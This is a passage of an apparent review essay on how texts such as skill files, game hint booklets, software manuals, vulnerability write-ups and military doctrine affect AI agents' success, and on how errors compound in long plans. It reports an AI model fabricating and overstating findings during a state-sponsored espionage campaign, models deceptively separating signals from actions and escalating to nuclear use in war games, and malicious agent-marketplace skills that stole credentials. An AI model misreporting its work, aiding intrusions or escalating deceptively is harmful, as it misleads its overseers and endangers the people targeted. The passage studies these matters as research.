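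A weak model may gain little from a good file. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest score without files, also gained the least, from 16.0% to 20.1%. But MiniMax M2.7 with files (34.9%) slightly outscored GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%), although GLM 5.1 scored much higher when neither had files.

Scores rose most in natural science, from 42.0% to 70.8%. Software engineering rose from 37.6% to 49.2% and mathematics from 45.7% to 55.4%. Li and colleagues think files add less in fields that training text already covers well. Science started from a higher score than software, so room for improvement can't explain its larger gain. But each field had only 5 to 16 tasks, and the researchers inferred how well training text covers each field instead of measuring it.

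Thirteen tasks had lower scores with the files. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four of the 54 runs per task, so some of these drops may be chance. The researchers compared transcripts and found plausible causes. Some files prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen by itself, and some led it to use a tool it couldn't debug. These files described one correct method without saying when not to use it, so they failed the first test in Jiang and colleagues' definition.

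Short files also did better than long ones. The gain was 19.0 points with compact files, 21.5 with files of standard length, and 0.7 with comprehensive documentation. Tasks with four or more files gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. Length may not be the cause, since tasks that need a lot of documentation may simply be harder, but the results agree with the earlier finding that small models did better with short plan templates than with full records of past runs.

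An agent that opens other people's files also has to trust whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into an agent marketplace and used them to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Files that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write the skill files themselves, as they might if they had already learned the procedures in training. Three of the study's agents wrote their own files and then attempted the tasks with only those. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, while the human files raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

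The transcripts suggest that this result only partly reflects human writers knowing something the models didn't. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, and writing it used up effort that would otherwise have gone into the task. Only the third cause, files that presented errors as fact, has to do with knowledge. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, the loss was only 1.3 points.

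Models do much better when they can try a task before they write guidance for it. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a nearly empty file that names the task but gives no guidance. One agent attempts the task. A second agent, running on the same model, reads the record of what went wrong, writes one or two revised files and has them tested. A separate reviewer then rejects any revision that can't have caused an improvement, for instance because the first agent never opened it. The second agent can make up to four revisions. Its own instructions are also a skill file, which the system had already improved in the same way on other tasks.

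Tao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the model GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

| Field (number of tasks) | No file | Human-written file | Machine-improved file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
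| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

When the same model wrote its own file before starting, as in the SkillsBench experiment, it scored 42.9%. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the difference between 42.9% and 60.7% must come mostly from trying things, seeing the results and revising.

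The system had an advantage over the human writers because it tuned a separate file for each task, guided by a scoring program, whereas they wrote for a whole class of problems without reference to the benchmark. Even so, the human files did better in cybersecurity, science and finance, and in cybersecurity the machine-improved files were no better than no file. The system did best in mathematics, software and media. Li and colleagues found that human files added least in two of those fields. This pattern would make sense if the model already knew most of what it needed there and only had to discover which parts worked, but that is a guess because each field had so few tasks.

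People seem to have written some procedures that the agent couldn't easily find, and the agent seems to have found others that nobody had written for it. On tasks that the agent never solved without a file but solved at least 40% of the time with a human-written one, it succeeded 29.2% of the time with machine-improved files. On 19 tasks that it couldn't solve either by itself or with human-written files, it succeeded 30.5% of the time with machine-improved ones. Grouping tasks by the same scores being compared exaggerates both differences.

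More revisions also helped. On a subset of tasks where the method was known to work, the agent passed 12.5% of them without a file, 47.5% after one revision and 82.5% after up to eight. The method only applies where a program can score the results reliably, as Tao and colleagues note, so it does not extend to a task like bribing an official.

### Hint booklets for adventure games

Skill files describe procedures for ordinary professional work. Puzzle hints are more like stratagems, since they suggest an idea and leave most of the execution to the player.

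*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open door". A game can take a person more than 30 hours and may require hundreds of precise commands. Each model played every game with and without InvisiClues, the official hint booklets that Infocom had sold separately. The model could type up to 500 commands and had no outside tools. The researchers measured progress as the share of necessary milestones that the model reached.

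| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

No model finished any game without the hints. Raising the command limit from 500 to 800 only took GPT-5 from 37.8% to 41.2% without hints and from 70.0% to 74.7% with them, so running out of commands wasn't the main obstacle.

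The booklets pose questions that a stuck player might ask and answer them in steps, starting with a vague hint, whereas a walkthrough lists the commands to type from beginning to end. *Zork I*, for example, has a dam with a control panel. The answers reveal that the player can turn a bolt, that this takes a wrench, and that the panel has to be switched on first. The player still has to find the wrench, get to the right room and do everything in a workable order. Some hints save the player from wasting time. In *Wishbringer*, the hints about a locked gate explain that only the gravedigger has the key, that he is nowhere around, and that the player should leave another way. Histories and security reports rarely record dead ends like that.

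Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini made almost the same progress without hints, but the booklets raised Gemini's progress by 37 points and Grok 3 mini's by only 10. Agents that perform similarly unaided can therefore differ widely in how well they use a text, and testing them only without one could miss this.

The models could also undo their mistakes, because the game saved automatically after every command and let them return to any earlier point. Without this feature, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each made over 10 points less progress. People carrying out a real plan, such as the Trojan horse, could not have undone a failure this way.

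Fans have shared complete walkthroughs of these games online for decades, so models trained on web text have probably seen some. If they have, GPT-5 scored 37.8% without hints despite having trained on the solutions, and the 32 points it gained with hints show how much better it does with hints in its prompt than with only the fuller walkthroughs in its training data. This would fit the evidence that models usually recall little from a single page of training text. If the models never saw a walkthrough, the 32 points measure what the hints add for a player who doesn't know the game. A hint might also remind the model of a walkthrough it couldn't otherwise recall. Testing models on newly written games with newly written hints would help to separate these explanations.

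All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. An agent that could finish the games unaided would gain little from a booklet except speed.

### Manuals for unfamiliar software

A software manual is less convenient for an agent than a skill file. Its writers didn't have the agent's task in mind, it may have hundreds of sections, and it often describes a different version of the program from the one the agent is using.

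*Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses two fairly small agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA, that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. For each task, the system finds the relevant sections of the manual and gives them to a larger model, which writes a step-by-step plan. The agent follows the plan, choosing each action based on what is on the screen. The system also uses the manual to create practice tasks and trains the agent on its own attempts at them.

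On five applications, including a spreadsheet program and an image editor, planning and practice together raised the success rate of UI-TARS from 36.8% to 47.3% and that of EvoCUA from 47.5% to 53.7%. The gains were larger on the workplace messaging program Slack, where UI-TARS rose from 26.7% to 49.3% and EvoCUA from 32.7% to 51.3%. The researchers suggest that the agents had seen less of Slack in training. This matches the pattern in SkillsBench, but the Slack test had only 30 tasks, and another language model judged success from the last five screenshots.

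The researchers tested planning and practice separately in the spreadsheet program. UI-TARS succeeded on 14.5% of tasks by itself, 14.9% after practice alone, 25.5% with plans alone and 34.0% with both. Practice on tasks drawn from the manual did almost nothing unless the agent also had a plan. The 14.9% and 25.5% figures come from single runs, and the agent's unaided score varied a good deal from run to run, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain.

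It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the manual. The planner had 27 billion weights and UI-TARS had 7 billion, so part of the gain may have come from a bigger model's advice. In one example, UI-TARS by itself repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. With a plan based on the manual, it used a keyboard shortcut and finished in five steps. With a plan written without the manual, it finished in seven. In this one case, having a plan made the difference between failure and success, and the manual saved two steps. The researchers would need to compare plans with and without the manual on every task to know whether this is typical.

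Years earlier, a program had similarly used the manual for the strategy game *Civilization II* to learn to play it better, although that game, unlike a spreadsheet, has opponents.

### Published flaws and break-in notes

Computer security has the widest range of results. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in real software. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it was given their published descriptions, but only 7% (one flaw) without them.

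These descriptions identify a flaw in a product but don't usually provide a finished procedure for exploiting it. The agent didn't have to find the flaw, but it still had to work out how to use it. The agent could also search the web, so a description may have led it to further texts. The test was small, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Later models are much better at finding flaws by themselves, so a description should help them less.

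A test from May 2026 found a much smaller benefit. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 180 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had tried to solve 15 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice targets solved by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It attempted each challenge three times with each of four amounts of written guidance.

With almost no guidance, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%). It succeeded in 37 with lessons from earlier sessions, 38 with a set of templates for different types of problem, and 39 (86.7%) with everything together. The full guidance contained about 60 times as much text as the minimal version. The 8.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6.

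Chacko and colleagues suggest that the agent hardly needed the guidance because its tools returned quick, clear and consistently structured results. An agent that learns within seconds that an attempt has failed can correct itself without written guidance. They predict that skill files help less the better the feedback is, but note that nobody has tested this directly.

*When Skills Don't Help* also mentions another possible explanation, that the agent may already have been so good at these challenges that it had little room to improve. The formula for g supports this. The full guidance cut the number of failed runs from ten to six, removing 40% of the failures, while the files in SkillsBench removed about 25% on average. By this measure, the paper's title claims more than its data support. On the seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, human-written files raised the average pass rate from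 29.5% to 48.4%.

On one part of the test, more guidance may have done harm. The agent failed all three attempts with minimal guidance, succeeded in two of three with the templates, and succeeded in one of three with all the guidance. The extra material included lessons from past sessions that led it towards a method unsuited to the problem. Three attempts prove very little, but officials made the same kind of mistake with swine flu in 1976, when they chose the wrong response because of a vivid past case.

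An agent can also use a procedure that someone has already turned into a program. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. According to the company, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools and wrote little malware of their own. Anthropic also said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

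This was a real operation with no comparison group, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account. It does show that the attackers didn't need new methods to get into some of their targets. This suggests that a plan can be dangerous without being unprecedented, though here people supplied the goal and much of the judgement.

### What this means for the moderate version

In most of these experiments, agents with a relevant text succeeded more often, as the moderate version of the argument (texts shorten the search, but the agent must still check) predicts. The sceptical version, that texts mainly teach models to write plausible plans, fits these results poorly, because the SkillsBench gains were measured by programs that test results, regardless of how convincing a plan sounds. The sceptical version does fit the files that models wrote before trying anything, some of which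 were fluent but wrong.

The moderate version also predicts that an agent will get much less benefit from a text if it can't check its work. Chacko and colleagues' hypothesis implies the opposite, because if feedback makes texts less necessary, removing feedback should make them more valuable. Deciding between the two would require testing agents with and without a text under both good and poor feedback, which none of these experiments did.

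Both predictions could be right for different texts. If a procedure is accurate and fits the situation, an agent without feedback can follow it step by step, and will need it more than an agent with feedback. But if the text is out of date or only roughly relevant, the agent has to find the mistakes, and without feedback it will follow them along with the rest. Skill files written by experts for stable software are mostly accurate, while stories about deceiving people are mostly only roughly relevant, and their advice is also the hardest for an agent to test safely beforehand.

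## Military doctrine in machine-made plans and war games

A military staff can't try out an invasion in advance, whereas an agent following a software manual soon finds out whether its actions worked. Armed forces have written a great deal about how to plan without that feedback. Several research teams have now given those texts to language models or asked models to do the work the texts describe.

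### From doctrine to a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps. In mission analysis, the staff works out what its superiors want and what stands in the way. It then develops several courses of action and analyses each one, often by playing it through in a war game. Finally, the commander picks one. During planning, intelligence officers estimate the enemy's likely courses of action, and a bad estimate can spoil every plan that relies on it.

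Doctrine specifies what each step should produce. A mission analysis, for example, lists the tasks an order states and those it only implies, the limits on what the force may do, the facts, the assumptions and the risks. A course of action must be feasible with the available time, space and resources, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other options. A reader can check whether plans are distinguishable by comparing them on paper, but the other three criteria depend on what would happen if somebody carried the plan out.

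Researchers have tried language models at all four steps. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested the first. Planning experts invented ten crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and wrote 1,257 checklist items covering what a good analysis should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. Twenty models read the packets and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. Another language model, which didn't see the packets, marked each brief against the checklist.

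The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that depended on combining several facts, and 33% of those the model had to infer. The models did well at carrying forward the limits on an operation (72%) and badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%). About 60% of the failures were omissions.

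In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba from the air while its planners draw up contingency plans for regime change. A good brief points out that the two efforts must stay separate, or the protection will look like a pretext for invasion. The experts classed this point as an inference, but the packet's strategic summary contains almost the same words. Their categories may not clearly separate points that can be read in the packet from those that require judgement.

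The word limit may also have lowered the models' scores, since a typical scenario had about 126 items, which left 24 words for each. But the same steps scored lowest even in briefs that stayed under the limit. A bigger limitation is that no human staff took the test, so nobody knows whether 62% is a poor score. Four professional planners who graded a sample of the verdicts agreed only moderately with one another.

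Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed their test on the assumption that all the models had seen the relevant doctrine in training. As Clausewitz would have expected, general doctrine on what a mission analysis should contain evidently wasn't enough for a model to work out what this particular one should contain.

### Putting doctrine into the model

COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early system for the second step, put doctrine directly into the prompt. It was built at the US Army Research Laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo. The doctrine is only a few sentences long. It lists six forms of manoeuvre, including the envelopment Hannibal used at Cannae, along with four offensive and three defensive tasks. It doesn't explain how to carry out any of them, so that knowledge had to come from the model's training.

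The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. The game's software controlled 17 enemy units, which mostly took up fixed positions and fired at anything that came within range. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and couldn't change it during the battle. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost.

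Even without human help, the version of COA-GPT that read only text scored higher on average than earlier AI programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version used human feedback and scored 3.4% below an expert player, who could direct the units throughout. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, perhaps because it couldn't adjust its orders.

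The human feedback was a fixed script of instructions to first send aviation against the enemy's aviation, then divide most of the remaining force into two groups and attack the artillery. Some of the credit for the best score therefore goes to whoever wrote the script. Goecks and Waytowich report no run without the doctrine, so their results can't show whether its few sentences made any difference.

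Later systems use more doctrine. One method is retrieval, in which software searches a library for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) considers how to extend this to diagrams and maps, which air planners need as much as text. Another method is to train a model on doctrine. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a 70-billion-weight model trained on 336 doctrinal publications and on campaign data going back to 1900. By its developers' own figures, the model raised consistency with doctrine from 68% under manual review to 91%, though a plan can be consistent with doctrine and still fail.

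Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, focused on testing plans more rigorously, because a plan that looks reasonable on paper may still fail against an enemy who reacts. In their system, one language-model agent explores routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the units, and a validator checks hard limits. The finished plan then runs in a combat simulator against an opponent that uses a world model to predict where the most important units will go and moves its defences to meet them.

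The system improved mission success by 19.4% and reduced cost by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote its plan in a single step. This result fits the moderate version of the argument about ready-made plans, in which the agent must still check what it borrows. But the headline figures don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of dividing the work.

### The Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For the second, held that summer, companies had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

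A general involved in the project sounded more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that not all of the machines' options were workable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to consider which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts can be true if some of the people's options were unworkable too.

The third trial, in September, covered a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the table compares them with the general's figures for the second trial.

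| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second trial, speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| Third trial, speed | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Third trial, options judged workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% comes from the best of several tools, and the official account gives no figure for the others. It also leaves out who judged the options, what standard they used, and which tools used language models.

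The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had prepared the data carefully, including by adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narratives into a form the tool could use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan it can execute.

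Ohlund attributes the machines' success largely to memory rather than doctrine. Before the trial, people and machines received the same 20 or so pages, including the commander's intentions and the odds that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. People got overwhelmed and forgot details, whereas "the computer does not forget". The participants had military training that the tools lacked, but in an hour of unfamiliar problems, that training seems to have mattered less than having the right numbers at hand.

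### Models in charge of states

In some war games, a language model has done the commander's job of choosing a course of action. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through invented crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

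On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more violent one, and only the side that took it knew it was accidental.

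Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing.

Results differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. No scenario was played both ways, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features.

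Payne also wanted to know whether the models would cite published strategists or just behave as those strategists describe. Gemini cited the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase from Cold War writing about the advantages of seeming reckless. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, which made it hard for opponents to predict. This looks like a plan borrowed from a text, though Gemini won only four of its twelve games against the other models.

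Payne says the models' behaviour also supports Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Robert Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other. This is weaker evidence that the models borrowed from these writers, because he built the game from their books. For example, he separated signals from actions with Schelling in mind, and a player in such a game will naturally make or break commitments.

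If the models were drawing on history, they left out an important part of it. No losing model followed the precedent of President Kennedy, who helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by making a concession. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and historians have written about that bargain for decades.

Payne summarizes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by the scenario's framing, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Those models are now obsolete, but Payne's results with newer ones don't suggest that the tendency has gone away.

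*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models read the situation in a war game, using multiple-choice questions taken from recorded matches. People scored 79.9 overall and the best model scored 58.2. On questions that required assessing the whole situation, people scored 85.9 and no model scored above 37.5. The models all handled images as well as text and dated from 2025 or earlier.

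### Judging a plan nobody has carried out

Nobody carried out any of these plans in a real operation, so every study needed a substitute for success.

| Study | Substitute for success | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Share of experts' items satisfied | A language model applying the experts' list |
| Henley (third Air Force trial) | Share of options judged workable | Not stated |
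| Payne | Winning against another model | The rules of the game |
| Goecks and Waytowich | Score in a simulated battle | A video game with a mostly passive enemy |
| Huang and colleagues | Success and cost in a simulated battle | A combat simulator with an enemy that reacts |

Experts who rate a plan, or write the checklist that others use to rate it, can reward only what is on the page. They may well notice a missing fuel supply. But the right headings and vocabulary also make a plan look like the work of a competent staff, and a language model trained on staff documents is good at producing both.

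Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, also relied on a scoring guide, which covered target choice, resource use, timing and protection of one's own force. Their 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorized, so that it couldn't just repeat what had happened. This is a sensible way to test reasoning, but it also removes the cases in which a model would be most likely to borrow a plan, so the benchmark can't measure how much borrowing helps.

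In a war game, an umpire or a rulebook decides what each move achieves. The earliest Prussian war games used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the choice between rules and judgement matters when the umpire is a language model. He took 378 moves from nine games, kept the dice rolls fixed, and had each model rule on the moves twice. When a rulebook set the odds and the model could only adjust them, its second ruling changed the outcome of 3% to 6% of the moves. When the model set the odds itself, the figure was 14% to 16%. The rulebook made the rulings more consistent, but Epstein stresses he didn't measure which rulings were right.

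Simulators have the same weakness, since a mistake in their rules can make a plan win. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assumption about doctrine can affect which plan is chosen. The program, run without a language model, generated eight possible enemy plans for each of 50 scenarios. Choosing by a mixture of quality and fit with doctrine, rather than by quality alone, changed the selected plan in 56% of the scenarios. On average, it raised the doctrine score by 0.106 and lowered the quality score by 0.041. Both scores are artificial, but the results show that a search for the most orthodox plan can miss one with a higher quality score.

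Vidra and colleagues also ran a simplified battle between the two sides. Its formula gives a side more combat power the better its plan fits doctrine, so a win can't be evidence that doctrine works.

To find out what doctrine contributes, researchers would have to run the same model on the same scenarios with and without the text, then play out both sets of plans. They have done this with skill files in ordinary work, but such a comparison is hard to find in research on military planning. Without one, a good result for a model with doctrine in its prompt shows that the whole system worked, but the model might have done as well without the doctrine.

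Even that comparison would be imperfect, because removing doctrine from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a doctrine that no model could have read about, written for a fictional army with unusual equipment.

Sceptics argue that strategy texts mainly teach models to write plausible plans. For now, this argument is harder to dismiss for military planning than for skill files, because much of the military evidence consists of ratings, and a plan can get good ratings just by sounding plausible. The simulated battles count against the sceptical argument because they tested the plans in action, though the enemy in COA-GPT's simulation barely responded.

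### Knowledge and judgement

A critic could go further and argue that better texts wouldn't help much, because strategic judgement takes more than knowledge of strategy. The gap in MA-Bench between stated facts and inferences supports this, as do some mistakes in Payne's games. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike, but gave that danger too little weight. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and lost the game that turn.

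Mazarr (2026) describes a similar pattern in the book chapter *AI as Strategist*. He ran strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. The exercises suggested to him that even models aware of the risks of escalation can escalate move by move towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that a model can escalate despite its familiarity with the literature's warnings.

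The best reply is that a planner needs less judgement if it can act often and see the results. Mazarr himself expects AI strategists to make dozens of moves a day, probing for an advantage. A model that misjudges most of its probes can abandon those and build on the few that work. Human judgement is not always a high standard either, since fewer than half of the options people produced in the third Air Force trial were workable.

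This reply is convincing for low-stakes, reversible moves, such as a diplomatic hint or an exercise on a government's own territory, but it fails for a nuclear strike, which nobody can try out first. Mazarr worries that a fast exchange of small moves could lead to a large one before any human leader has time to step in.

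## Carrying out a long plan

A planner with excellent judgement can still fail by getting an ordinary step wrong. Even if an agent has the right plan for its situation and nothing happens along the way to invalidate it, the plan's length can make it hard to carry out.

### How small errors add up

Say the plan has n steps. At each step the agent departs from the plan with probability p, perhaps by misreading a result or skipping an instruction. When it departs, it notices and repairs the damage with probability r. Each step then ruins the plan with probability p(1 − r), so the chance of finishing is

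success = (1 − p(1 − r))^n

| Steps | Chance of departing at each step | Success, no recovery | Success, recovering half the time | Success, recovering 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 32 | 1% | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 200 | 1% | 13% | 37% | 82% |

An agent that recovers from 90% of its departures from the plan does as well as one that makes a tenth as many departures but never recovers. Recovery also depends on the setting. The text adventures that Phan and colleagues used let models return to an earlier point, which made some mistakes easy to repair.

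The formula treats every step alike, but some steps in real plans leave almost no chance to recover from a mistake. If one of the Greeks inside the wooden horse had coughed and been heard, they would have had hardly any way to save the plan. A plan can't be more reliable than the riskiest of these steps, however well the agent handles the others.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest plan that an agent can finish with probability s:

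n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p(1 − r))

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a plan an agent can finish if it never recovers from a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 690 steps. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps therefore makes the longest feasible plan ten times longer.

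### Why an imitator drifts

A language model first learns by imitating text, and imitators tend to be bad at recovering from their own mistakes. For example, a learner driver who has only watched an expert stay in the middle of the lane has never seen how to steer back from the edge. After one small mistake, the learner is in a situation that no example covered and is likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem mathematically in 2010. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the imitator chooses a different action with probability ε. The task has H steps, and each wrong step costs at most 1. The result, as given in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), is that the imitator's expected extra cost is at most about

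min(H, εH²)

The imitator can make its first mistake at any of the H steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, losing up to H steps. Multiplying the number of steps, the probability and the loss gives εH². An imitator that could always return immediately to a familiar situation would lose only about εH. For a 50-step task with ε at 1%, that is a loss of about half a step with immediate recovery and as many as 25 steps without it.

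Later work has qualified this result. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that the squared term is unavoidable for plain imitation if ε is all we know about the imitator. But in the example that Ross and Bagnell used to prove this, a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly, so the example doesn't show that a learner with good demonstrations must drift so badly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the limit on the error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The same paper proves that letting the learner ask the expert what to do in unfamiliar situations doesn't reduce drift in the worst case.

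According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error from drift can grow exponentially with the number of steps, faster than the square, when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, and longer demonstrations don't help. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so the squared limit is probably the closer comparison.

Strategy texts are imperfect demonstrations because their writers tend to leave out failed attempts. A model that has read a thousand smooth accounts of break-ins has seen few examples of what to do after typing the wrong command. But after learning by imitation, a model goes through reinforcement learning, where it encounters its own mistakes and can learn to repair them. We can't tell from the theory how much a model trained in both ways will drift.

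### Testing execution by itself

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires only execution. They gave a model all the necessary knowledge in a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. They also gave it the plan, one word per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

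The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models handled the length almost perfectly but still did worse when their history contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. For a text predictor, a likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. This is much like the learner driver's problem, except that the unfamiliar situation is the model's own record of failure.

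Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned first were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason first, deleting the history also helped, but telling them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

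The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Large models that answered without reasoning managed at most six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 additions.

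These results make it hard to argue that language models will inevitably lose track of a task after a few dozen steps. But the task tested here has one correct action at each step, and the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues point out that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025, researchers disagreed about what it means when a model has the right method and still fails. Their example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and over a million for twenty.

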